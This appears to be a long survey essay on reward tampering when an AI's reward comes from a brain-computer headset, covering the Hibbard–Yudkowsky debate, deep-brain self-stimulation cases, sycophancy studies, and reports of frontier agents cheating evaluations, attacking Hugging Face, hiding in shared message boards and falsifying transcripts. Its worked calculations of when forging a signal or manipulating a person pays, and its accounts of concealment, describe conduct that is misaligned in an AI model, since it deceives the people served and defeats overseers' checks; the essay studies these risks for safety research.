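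A reward reading has the same problem. A flash of irritation at the plumber and a settled judgement that the machine planned the day badly can both carry a valid signature. So can approval from someone who is drunk, or who has learned that the machine becomes less helpful for a week when they disapprove. Erler and Müller mention a simpler case, the headsets that some schools and employers use to monitor attention. Even a headset that measures attention correctly may not distinguish attention to work from attention to a phone.

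Designers could send other signed measurements with each reading, such as the result of an alcohol test. They would have to decide in advance which conditions make a response invalid. An alcohol test can detect the wine, but no comparable test exists for approval that the machine obtained through a misleading account of the leak.

### A barrier and a machine that wants to cross it

A barrier makes tampering harder but leaves in place the incentive that Everitt and Hutter tried to remove, so a machine that fails once still has a reason to try something else. Suppose it makes one attempt a day, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Over three years, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 67%. The designers can lower that chance by repairing the weakness after a failed attempt or by switching the machine off, but only if they recognise the attempt.

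Engineers can strengthen parts of the barrier by proving mathematically that a program follows its specification, and Bagley and colleagues recommend doing so for BCIs wherever possible. Such a proof depends on assumptions about the hardware, such as that memory changes only when a program writes to it. Rowhammer violates that assumption, so it could still corrupt the data of a program that had been proven correct.

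The survey cites the cryptographers Niels Ferguson and Bruce Schneier, who compare many security systems to a tent with a bank vault door, whose builders argue about the door and ignore the canvas. A 128-bit signature is like the vault door, but the household machine can constantly search the rest of the system for weaknesses. The barrier is safe only as long as the designers find those weaknesses first. If the machine becomes better at finding them than its designers are, strengthening the signature further will not help.

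## What if the machine changes the person instead of the signal?

Suppose the designers have secured the whole channel, so that the household machine cannot reach the reward computer and every reading comes from the right person's brain. The machine can still raise its score by changing that person.

At 70% approval it earns an average of 0.4 an hour. Suppose that a month spent learning to plan better would raise approval to 75%, while a month of remarks about how fussy the person has become would raise it to 85%. Better planning would earn the machine 0.5 an hour and the remarks 0.7, so a reward maximiser makes the remarks. Every later approval is sincere and the decoder reports it correctly. Other changes to the person work in the same way:

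| Change | Example | Why the reading is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | The machine pours wine before giving bad news | The person does feel relaxed |
| Stimulation | An implant excites the brain area that the decoder reads | The activity does occur in the brain |
| Deception | The machine claims that a storm is coming, so the walk has to wait | The person is content, given what they believe |
| Persuasion | The machine hints for months that walks waste time | The person no longer minds missing them |
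| Replacement | The machine serves a critical owner so badly that they pass the headset to an easygoing flatmate | The flatmate does approve |

Replacement is easier with many customers. If 70 of a manufacturer's 100 customers approve and 30 disapprove, the average reading is 0.4. If the machine drives away 20 of the 30 who disapprove, the average rises to 0.75 even though its work has not improved. Counting each departed customer as −1 would remove that gain but, as with missing readings, would give the machine a reason to stop customers from leaving.

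### Hibbard's proposal and the euphoric drug

Bill Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human happiness led to a decade of argument. Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected fixed laws of conduct for robots because a very intelligent machine would look for loopholes in them. He proposed instead that simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build that ability into more intelligent machines as a permanent source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as reward. Hibbard already saw the danger that a machine maximising average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. He suggested a mother's love as a better model, since a mother values each child and helps where help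 is most needed.

In 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, challenged supporters of AI regulation to name one specific rule that a government could enforce. Hibbard (2003) offered a draft in an email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Any learning machine above a certain computing power, perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have to start with human happiness as its only source of reward, and experts in human behaviour would train the program that recognised happiness. Yudkowsky objected that a euphoric drug or quintillions of microscopic mannequins with happy expressions would satisfy this rule. The machine would seem to work until it had the power to produce them.

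Hibbard replied the next day that Yudkowsky was describing a simple reflex, not intelligence. He argued that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which happiness is associated with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared this to babies, who begin by valuing warmth, milk and smiles and grow to love their mothers. Hibbard said he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

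This explains how a machine could learn what usually makes people happy. But its model of the world would also include the drugs that make people sound happy. Hibbard rejects the doll because he cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, and a machine rewarded only for the sound would have no such reason to reject it.

### Smiley faces

The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used Hibbard's 2001 article as an example of technical failure. Yudkowsky asked whether a powerful machine that had learned to recognise smiles would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it. He added that he had revised the idea in 2004 so that the machine would keep relearning what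 counts as happiness, guided by whether people agreed with it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the smiley-face scenario contradictory, because the machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy and too stupid to tell a picture from a face.

Yudkowsky (2006) replied that greater intelligence would not help. People call the machine's result stupid because they compare it with what the designers wanted, but the machine compares it only with the criterion it has learned. The training examples cannot rule out molecular smiley faces, because none exist during training. Once the machine could make them, it would make enough to outweigh any frowns from its designers.

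Yudkowsky went further in *Magical Categories*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He argued that even if the machine's definition of a smile matched Hibbard's in every possible case, the machine would still do well by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles and making copies of them. He thought the 2004 revision had the same flaw, because the machine could mass-produce things that met its definition of happiness.

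In June 2006, Hibbard and Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, had the exchange that comes closest to discussing a brain-based reward. Powell suggested that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that the machine should reward long-term life satisfaction, which most people would not see in somebody whose pleasure centres never switched off. He added that Powell would not do this to anyone, so a machine that understood happiness as well as Powell did would not do it either. Powell answered that he held back because he cared about what people say they want, while the machine would care only about what makes them happy. Hibbard considered what people say an important part of how they express happiness.

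Hibbard's reply works if the machine judges each plan by the standards of people as they are now, much as Schmidhuber's program judged its plans by its current reward function. A plan that left people with permanently active pleasure centres would then score badly. But Hibbard also wanted the machine to keep relearning those standards as people changed. It could then alter people first and learn from them afterwards that they were satisfied.

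Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took Hibbard's side. He asked why a machine that has to check its plans with its programmers would rewire their brains before asking them. He thought such scenarios assumed a machine that treats its own conclusions as infallible while knowing that its reasoning can go wrong. His argument is convincing if the designers built the machine so that it cannot act without the check, but weaker if the machine earns reward whenever the programmers agree. Such a machine could accept that it makes mistakes and still find that changing the programmers is the surest way to get their agreement.

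Hibbard (2012) identified a different error himself in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, conceding that the machine would get more reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument but considered it moot. The error he admitted does not depend on poor recognition, since the modified people would be satisfied with their lives.

### Which objections apply to a headset?

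Smiley faces and mannequins would fool a camera more easily than a headset that accepts readings from only one living brain. They matter for a headset mainly if the machine's reward grows with the number of connected brains, because the machine could then gain by connecting people who are easy to please.

The objection about training examples applies to any decoder. Its makers calibrate it on recordings of ordinary reactions, which don't determine whether activity in a drugged or stimulated brain should count as approval.

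The euphoric drug is a greater problem for a headset than for Hibbard's original design. A machine that watched faces and heard voices might notice a vacant stare or slurred speech and count them against the drug. The headset reads only brain activity, which the drug changes directly. Hibbard's objection still applies in full, because a better decoder would only detect the modified person's satisfaction more accurately.

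### People who could stimulate their own brains

A few patients have been able to switch on rewarding brain stimulation themselves. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Surgeons had implanted it to treat chronic pain, according to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), which quotes the case report at length. She found that it also produced erotic sensations, which were strongest when she ran it continuously at 75% of full power and added short bursts at maximum.

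At the worst times she used the stimulator all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She continued despite episodes of racing heartbeat. Portenoy and colleagues found that stimulation also weakened the left side of her body, dulled sensation there and impaired her verbal abilities. At times she begged someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but she soon demanded it back.

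If the household machine could offer such stimulation, it might not need to force anything on the person, who would ask for more and help defeat the safeguards. The case also shows that a strong desire can conflict with what the same person asks for at another time. A headset that read her desire for the next burst as approval would have missed her request to take the device away.

Portenoy and colleagues concluded that this case established the *potential* for addiction to deep brain stimulation, but one patient cannot show how common such addiction is. She also had chronic pain and an electrode in one particular place. *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease for six months after surgery and found that their desire to control the stimulation themselves fell. That counts against the idea that anyone with an electrode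 would become compulsive. However, their treatment was meant to improve movement, not to produce pleasure, so neither study shows what a healthy person would do with an electrode placed for pleasure.

Milder effects on mood may be a better guide to what a machine could exploit. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Patients* reports interviews with 18 patients. Seven described unusually high spirits for about two days after a change in settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most of them enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, though two found it a bit too much. A decoder of approval would probably have given those two days very high scores, whatever else was happening in the patients' lives.

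Frequent stimulation does not always mean pleasure either. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients who stimulated certain brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Drugs can also separate wanting from liking, as the current may have done in Olds's rats. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the medicine L-DOPA raises dopamine without making people rate their feelings as more pleasant. The size of a dopamine surge is a better predictor of how much more of a drug people want than of how much they like it.

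### Machines trained on people's approval

The household machine has no electrode, so it would have to change the person mostly through what it says and does. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models trained to win approval from simulated users learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everybody else. Further safety training and filtering by another language model helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

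Such selective behaviour is hard to catch. If 2% of users are susceptible and a reviewer reads 20 conversations chosen at random, the reviewer has about a 67% chance of seeing no susceptible user. If a manufacturer trained one household machine on readings from thousands of headsets, the machine might likewise plan honestly for most wearers and flatter those whose approval rises with flattery.

The users in that study were programs, but later evidence involves real people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become excessively flattering. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. People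 who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated those answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again.

A reward-maximising machine could exploit answers that earn higher ratings but have a worse effect on the person. The researchers in the 2025 experiments chose the flattering answers themselves, so those experiments don't show that training would discover this particular effect. Together with the results from simulated users, however, they make it plausible that it would.

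### When a brain interface learns to please

Similar problems could arise inside a BCI that adapts to its user. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting". It means that an AI system assisting a BCI user becomes better at some short-term measure of success while it drifts away from the user's lasting goals. In symbols, for a change a in the assistance,

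ΔP_proximal(a) > 0 while ΔG_durable(a) < 0

where P is the short-term measure, G is a goal that the user or a clinician set beforehand, and Δ means the change in each. For example, an interface that turns brain signals into speech might learn to finish the user's sentences. Conversation speeds up because accepting a fluent suggestion takes less effort than correcting it, but the sentences gradually stop expressing what the user meant.

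The definition requires the assistance to adapt over repeated use. A system that completed sentences too eagerly from its first day would have a different design fault. The decline must also come from the assistance, not from bad decoding. Nagarajan suggests testing this by feeding identical decoded signals to several forms of assistance and comparing the results. Researchers could also withdraw the assistance and see what the user can still do.

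As a safeguard, the system would act quickly when the user's intention is clear and little is at stake. Otherwise it would offer alternatives, ask for confirmation or return control to the user. A household machine designed this way would ask before cancelling the walk. Neuroadaptive overfitting is still a proposal, since Nagarajan's paper contains no experiment and nobody has measured the effect as she defines it.

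There is also some evidence that brain recordings can help people whom a machine has misled. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, had people do a drone surveillance task in virtual reality with cues from an AI adviser, some of which were wrong. A classifier estimated each person's confidence from EEG recorded before they responded. In an offline simulation, the researchers then combined individual decisions into team decisions in different ways. With teams of eight, a heavy workload and a wrong cue, the accuracies were:

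| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% |
| Votes weighted by the confidence that people reported | 54.4% |
| EEG and reported confidence combined | 63.2% |
| EEG confidence alone | 68.3% |
| Best individual | 82.6% |

The adviser made the majority vote worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. The EEG seemed to retain information about the right answer that people's decisions had lost, and adding their reported confidence made the result worse. Baker and colleagues are less clear about why. In some passages they credit visual areas at the back of the head, and in another they credit signs of mental effort at frontal and motor sites.

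This is mildly encouraging for the headset, because a reading taken early enough might resist a false suggestion about something the person can see. In the drone task, though, participants could see the evidence. If the household machine closes the door to a room with a leak, no information about the water reaches the person's brain. The experiment also tested cues that misled people for a moment, which is very different from months of persuasion.

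### A change of mind

The machine should be allowed to change people in some ways. A good teacher or friend changes what people care about, and a machine that never did so would be a poor adviser. The designers need to prevent manipulation while still allowing this kind of influence.

Suppose that in January the person wants to keep Saturdays free for work. The machine points out, correctly, that they have turned down their sister's last six invitations. They are annoyed, but think about it for some weeks, talk to a friend and visit their sister. By June they want to spend most Saturdays with their family.

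This change increases the machine's reward. If the person approves of half the hours on a working Saturday and 80% of the hours on a family one, switching from the first to the second raises the machine's daily total from 0 to 6. The machine could get the same 6 points dishonestly, by running noisy appliances whenever the person tried to work and inventing a colleague's remark that they were overdoing it. The readings in June could be identical in both cases, so a remedy has to use other information to tell them apart.

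### Giving the machine no write access

The simplest remedy is to stop the machine from stimulating the brain at all. Changing the stimulation can affect much more than mood. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who, two days after surgery, attacked medical staff and his family and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His doctors found that his aggression varied with the strength of the stimulation. A 1963 experiment shows how much power the person choosing the settings can have. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* recounts how researchers gave a 35-year-old man a lever and a button connected to electrodes in his brain, then changed which electrodes the controls activated. The article treats this as a clear case of mind control.

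Some patients need stimulation that adjusts itself, so a complete ban is impractical. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control. One thought the worry would be greater for devices that adjust mood than for those that treat a tremor, because people see mood as part of who they are. For patients who need adaptive stimulation, designers could at least prevent any program whose reward is read from the same brain from changing the stimulation settings.

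In the Saturday case, the remedy allows both the honest conversation and the invented remark, because speech doesn't require access to the brain. It is also unclear what counts as "write access". Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) mention two consumer headbands that monitor EEG and play sounds intended to influence brain activity. The household machine could do something similar with an ordinary loudspeaker.

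### Using the person's earlier values

If the machine judges what happens in June by the values the person held in January, it gains nothing by changing those values. The noisy appliances and the invented remark would earn no reward, since they would only disrupt Saturdays that the person, in January, wanted for work. But the machine would also have no reason to mention the sister. If the person changed their mind anyway, the machine would keep trying to reserve their Saturdays for work, against their new wishes.

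Under the counterfactual learning described earlier, the machine would aim instead at what the person would have come to want without it. The machine might then ignore this change of mind, as it might ignore an enthusiasm for swimming that began with its own suggestion.

A better version would use the person's January standards for changing their mind, rather than their January plans for Saturday. They might accept any change they reached from true information, with time to think and the freedom to consult others. The honest conversation meets that standard, but the invented remark doesn't. Checking this would require a trustworthy record of what the machine had said and done.

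This still depends on the person having had reasonable standards to begin with. Someone in a sect, for example, might have promised never to listen to outsiders. It also becomes harder over the years to find an earlier self that the machine had not influenced, and someone who grew up with such a machine may never have had one.

### Asking the person later

Later review would let the person decide whether a change was an improvement. Philosophers have long used a similar test of autonomy. According to *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, some theories hold that people act autonomously on a desire only if they also want that desire to move them. Others require them to believe that what they desire is valuable. Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict fails the first test because he wants a drug but wishes the desire had no power over him. Portenoy's patient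 seems to have been in that position whenever she begged for less access to the stimulator.

The timing matters, because she gave the opposite answer soon afterwards. A review would be just as unreliable during the two days of high spirits that some patients had after a change in settings. It would be safer to wait until the effect had passed and ask more than once.

In the Saturday case, simply asking the person in June whether they endorse the change would not help, because they would say yes whether or not the machine had lied. The reviewer should first tell them how the change came about. They might well reconsider if they learned that the machine had invented the colleague's remark, but hearing about the six refusals would change nothing, because they already knew about those. Their endorsement is therefore better evidence if they give it after hearing a full account of what caused the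 change.

The review can fail, because a person can become so attached to their new life that they forgive the lie. If the machine were also rewarded for passing the review, it would gain by making changes too deep for the person to regret. Rewarding long-term satisfaction has the same weakness, as Hibbard acknowledged in 2012.

### Duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality

Doctors and lawyers know more than their patients and clients and have power over their interests. The law therefore treats them as fiduciaries, who must act for the patient's or client's benefit. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose similar duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality for AI models that interpret brain signals. They argue that users cannot easily tell when such a model exploits them, because they cannot see how it reads their brain activity. They would build the duties into the technology through a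 "guardian model" and training, and support them with legislation and oversight bodies.

This remedy fits the Saturday case best, because a fiduciary is allowed to change a client's mind. A lawyer may persuade a client to drop a hopeless lawsuit by explaining the evidence honestly, but not by inventing evidence. Loyalty would also require the machine to disclose, before advising the person, that it gains 6 points from each Saturday they spend with their sister, or require its designers to remove that gain.

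It is hard to turn the duty into something a machine follows. A guardian model would have to judge whether the advice served the person, and that depends on whether January's values or June's should count. If the guardian learned its answer from the person's approval, the household machine could influence the guardian by influencing the person. A court would face a similar question, but it could examine records, hear from the sister and the colleague, and order the manufacturer to pay. The risk of having to pay gives the manufacturer a reason to keep accurate records and avoid rewarding manipulation, but only if somebody is likely to notice that the person has changed and ask why.

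## At what level of capability does tampering become a practical threat?

To tamper with its reward on purpose, the household machine would need four abilities:

- Knowledge: it has worked out that its reward comes from a headset, through a decoder and a radio link.
- Reach: it can affect some part of that channel, for example by transmitting in the headset's format.
- Foresight: it plans far enough ahead to accept a loss now for a larger gain later.
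- Concealment: it can keep people from noticing the forgery, or from acting on what they notice.

A machine can have some of these without the others. For example, a language model may be able to describe the whole channel but have no transmitter, while a very simple learning program may have direct access to its own score but no representation of a headset.

### When an attempt pays

Suppose honest work earns a machine 0.4 points a step. Preparing to tamper takes 20 steps, during which it earns nothing. If the attempt succeeds, which has probability p, the machine earns 1 point for every remaining step. If it fails, people shut the machine down and it earns nothing more. Over T steps, honest work earns 0.4T and tampering earns p(T − 20) on average, so tampering pays if

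p > 0.4T / (T − 20)

Over 30 steps, honest work earns 12 points and a successful forgery earns only 10, so tampering is not worthwhile even if success is certain. Over 100 steps, honest work earns 40 points and a successful forgery earns 80, so the machine needs a better than 50% chance of success. Over 1,000 steps, that threshold drops to about 41%, and it never falls below 40%, however far ahead the machine plans.

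If nobody punishes a failed attempt and the machine goes back to work, it loses only the 8 points it would have earned during the preparation. Over 100 steps, a success adds 0.6 × 80 = 48 points, so the threshold is 8/48, or about 17%.

| Steps the machine plans over | Failure means shutdown | Failure goes unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | never pays | never pays |
| 100 | 50% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 1.4% |

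A more capable machine may also prepare faster. If preparation takes 2 steps instead of 20, tampering can be worthwhile even over 30 steps, given a 43% chance of success.

The chance of success can rise quickly too, because several things must all go right. Suppose the machine must understand the channel, send a valid message and hide the transmitter, with an independent 75% chance of managing each. It succeeds 42% of the time, which is too low for tampering to be worthwhile in the 100-step case. At 80% for each, it succeeds 51% of the time, which is high enough. A modest general improvement can therefore lead a machine that never tried to tamper to do so at the first opportunity, and its earlier good behaviour would have given little warning. Yudkowsky made the same objection to Hibbard's design, which he thought would seem to work until the machine had the power to defeat it.

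The forgery also has to stay hidden. A machine that plans further ahead would lose more legitimate reward if people discovered the forgery and shut the machine down, so the risk of discovery must be lower for forgery to be worthwhile.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that people's power to override a machine lowers the value of almost any goal that the machine regards as settled. The machine has an incentive to weaken that power only if some available action would do so at a net gain. If there is no such action, Clark calls the lost value a "regret". Below the threshold, the household machine has only a regret, which can become an incentive without any change in the machine's objective.

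### Tampering by trial and error

The thresholds apply to a machine that plans. A machine that learns by trial and error only needs to be able to reach the signal, since it can stumble on an action that raises its score and repeat it. If it picks at random from seven actions and one of them tampers with the signal, it will find that action almost at once, but if tampering takes an exact sequence of ten such actions, a random attempt will succeed about once in 282 million tries.

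The language models that Africa and Ting trained could tamper easily, because they only had to give their own work a high grade. They inflated their grades most on the summarising task, where quality is hardest to judge. Africa and Ting suspect that a guaranteed high grade is more attractive when the reward for honest work is uncertain. This agrees with the formula above, in which a lower reward for honest work lowers the threshold for tampering.

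They add that a larger model might not inflate its grades, or might do so more subtly. They also warn that separating grades from rewards, which removed much of the inflation, may not be enough for a model that understands its situation. Such a model could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it or what data they train it on next.

A weak learner can even do worse than its reward asks of it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small agents in a grid world where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, the agents had three artificial "needs": to explore, to grasp an object and to open a door. Each need h lies between 0 and 1, grows over time and falls when the agent satisfies it. Their combined strength, the drive, is

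D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and the agent earns D(t) − D(t+1) at each step, so it gains by reducing the drive. When we add these rewards over an episode, everything cancels except the first drive minus the last. All three needs start at 0.5, so the first drive is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and no agent can earn more than 0.75 points from its needs in one episode. A designer might reasonably think that a reward with such a low ceiling isn't worth gaming.

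Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. The best policy uses this action once or twice and still walks to the goal, scoring at least 1.46 points on each of 200 sampled layouts. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, did not find this policy. Agents with the reset action ended up with about 0.7 points an episode, less than half of what was possible. They learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 matched runs without the action. In a second grid world, they learned it in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without the action.

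Metoyer describes these agents as having failed to learn the task, which is more careful than saying they learned to tamper. Their behaviour stayed close to random, and in one setting they used the reset on only 6% of steps, whereas a random agent would use it on 14%. Their needs were so easily met that they probably had too little reason to do anything in particular.

The comparison with no needs at all may matter more for a brain-based reward. In one version of the first grid world, agents learned the task in 11 of 20 runs from the goal reward alone. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but adding both the needs and the reset lowered it to 1. Researchers similarly add brain signals to a robot's reward to help it learn when the ordinary reward is sparse. If the robot can easily satisfy the added signal by itself, it may learn less than it would have without the signal.

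Metoyer also penalised the agents for each reset. With a penalty of 0.01 points they learned the task in 3 of 20 runs, and with 0.1 points they learned it in all 20. This is encouraging, but the penalty was easy to apply because the program detected when an agent pressed the reset. In a house, somebody would first have to detect the forgery. The penalty would also have to be far larger, because the household machine gains 0.6 points from every forged hour, while in a simplified version of Metoyer's grid, tampering was worth only about 0.01 points an episode at the same settings.

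Metoyer registered most of the predictions before training and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, including the hypothesis that agents would keep tampering despite a penalty of 0.1. Registering predictions and reporting the failures makes the main result more credible, although it comes from two small worlds and one algorithm. After the experiments, Metoyer calculated that the best policy still reaches the goal.

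Earlier work that Metoyer cites suggests how such behaviour may grow with capability. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents exploit badly specified rewards more, sometimes with sudden jumps. In 2024 Denison and colleagues found that language models trained in environments they could game can go on to tamper with their own reward. The difficulty of tampering therefore offers less protection. A household machine might never stumble on the headset's radio format, but it could learn from easier exploits, such as serving ice cream every hour, that its score is worth attacking. Çağatan and Zhao later gave language-model agents text versions of grid worlds designed to test safety. During training, the agents became stuck in strategies that brought quick reward before they had discovered safer ones.

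### Cheating by the most capable models

By 2026 the most capable models were cheating often enough to disrupt tests of their abilities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

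METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| How METR counts attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
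| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR regards none of these figures as robust, and they also show a difficulty in setting any capability threshold for tampering. A tester measuring how well a model writes software should count cheating as failure, but one testing whether it could forge a headset's messages should perhaps count it as success.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it examined attempted to cheat in cybersecurity tests, with no clear trend in the rate as models became more capable. AISI concludes that training methods strongly influence the rate. It adds that the danger could grow even if the rate stayed the same, since a more capable model may find cheats that are harder to detect and do more damage. The reported rates are probably too low, because AISI relied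 on an automated monitor that may miss some attempts.

When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A designer therefore could not safely replace the headset's alarms by asking the household machine whether it had cheated.

AI agents' ability to get away with something serious has lagged behind their tendency to cheat. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to stop it. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. Companies could withdraw from the exercise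 without METR announcing it, so the report was not designed as a strong form of public accountability.

The agents' goals also matter. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their tasks, deceived their operators or both. On the hardest tests, 16% of successful runs involved cheating. METR's *June 2026 progress report* adds that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. However, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

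In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks went much further to influence a score. The test designers had unintentionally made some of the tasks impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, shared an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype not intended for release.

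The incident is a useful test of the four abilities. The agents had plenty of reach, but their knowledge of the scorer was partly wrong. Within hours they found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. They held back from using it because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not implemented that check, and the agents could have cheated successfully much earlier. A machine that misunderstands its reward channel may therefore do more damage than one that understands it, because it attacks defences that do not exist.

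The agents also studied how to conceal their actions by falsifying their own transcripts. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

The impossible tasks help explain why the agents tried so hard. If honest work earns nothing, the formula gives a threshold of zero, so any chance of success makes tampering worthwhile. AISI saw something similar when it accidentally set a test that no model could solve. One model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems. The household equivalent is a day when the person has flu and disapproves of everything. Designers could pause the reward on such days, but the machine might then gain by making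 a bad day look like an illness.

These findings do not prove that the models value a score for its own sake. A test score is not necessarily a training reward, and METR notes that the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats. Some agents in the July incident risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was only maximising its own score.

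### Has a capable system been rewarded from a brain?

The experiments with brain-derived rewards described earlier used much weaker learners: a simulated robot arm, a simulated car and the old language model GPT-2-large. Zhang and colleagues used a more capable system, GPT-4o, but did not train it on the EEG signal. A company could have gone further without publishing the result.

The learners in these experiments also had almost no means of tampering. The robot arm could not have disturbed recordings that researchers had made before it existed, so its record is no evidence about a machine that shares a house with the person wearing the headset. The evidence on cheating by capable models comes from software tests, where everything a model might change is a file or a program. A brain adds physical obstacles, but the decoder, the data link and the stored reward value are still software or electronics.

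### The argument that advanced agents would intervene

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would tamper for a reason that better training data cannot remove. The paper's idealised agent learns its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because every reward that arrives has also been sent. Demski's hard problem of wireheading arises for the same reason.

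Cohen and colleagues add an account of how the agent would act on the ambiguity. Suppose the household machine plans over 100 hours and considers two hypotheses: that its goal is the person's approval, or that its goal is the number it receives. It can test them by forging one message. If approval is the goal, the forged hour is worth nothing and the machine loses 0.4 points. If the number is the goal, the machine gains 0.6 points in each of the 100 hours, or 60 in total. The test is worthwhile if the machine gives the second hypothesis a probability above 0.7%. If the test carries a 10% risk of permanent shutdown, the required probability rises to about 8%.

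The argument rests on six assumptions, and each has a possible reply:

| Assumption about the agent | In the household | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| It thinks of hypotheses at least as well as people do | It considers that the number itself might be the goal | It can think of this without adopting it as a goal |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of finding out | It considers sending a test forgery | A machine that acts from trained habits may never plan such a test |
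| It has no strong initial bias towards the intended goal | It does not simply assume that the reward is about the person | Designers, or training on human language, might supply that bias |
| Testing is cheap | One forged hour costs 0.4 points | Monitoring and shutdown make the test expensive |
| Its actions are rich enough to make tampering possible | It can obtain a transmitter | Designers can restrict what it is able to do |
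| It can defeat the people who try to stop it | It keeps the forgery going | This is true only if it is more capable than its opponents |

Whether an agent is capable enough to tamper depends mostly on the last two assumptions. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a popular summary, notes that the assumption about rich actions fails for a simple AI with a restricted set of moves, but that internet access could make many complex moves available. It compares opposing an advanced agent to playing Go against AlphaGo.

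The first and third assumptions have caused more disagreement. If Turner is right that trained systems do not usually aim at reward, the argument fails at the start. Critics have compared such a system to a monk who knows that a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because it would change what he cares about. Cohen replies that an agent that uses its rewards to refine its idea of success, and then pursues success, will behave as the argument predicts whatever its deeper motive.

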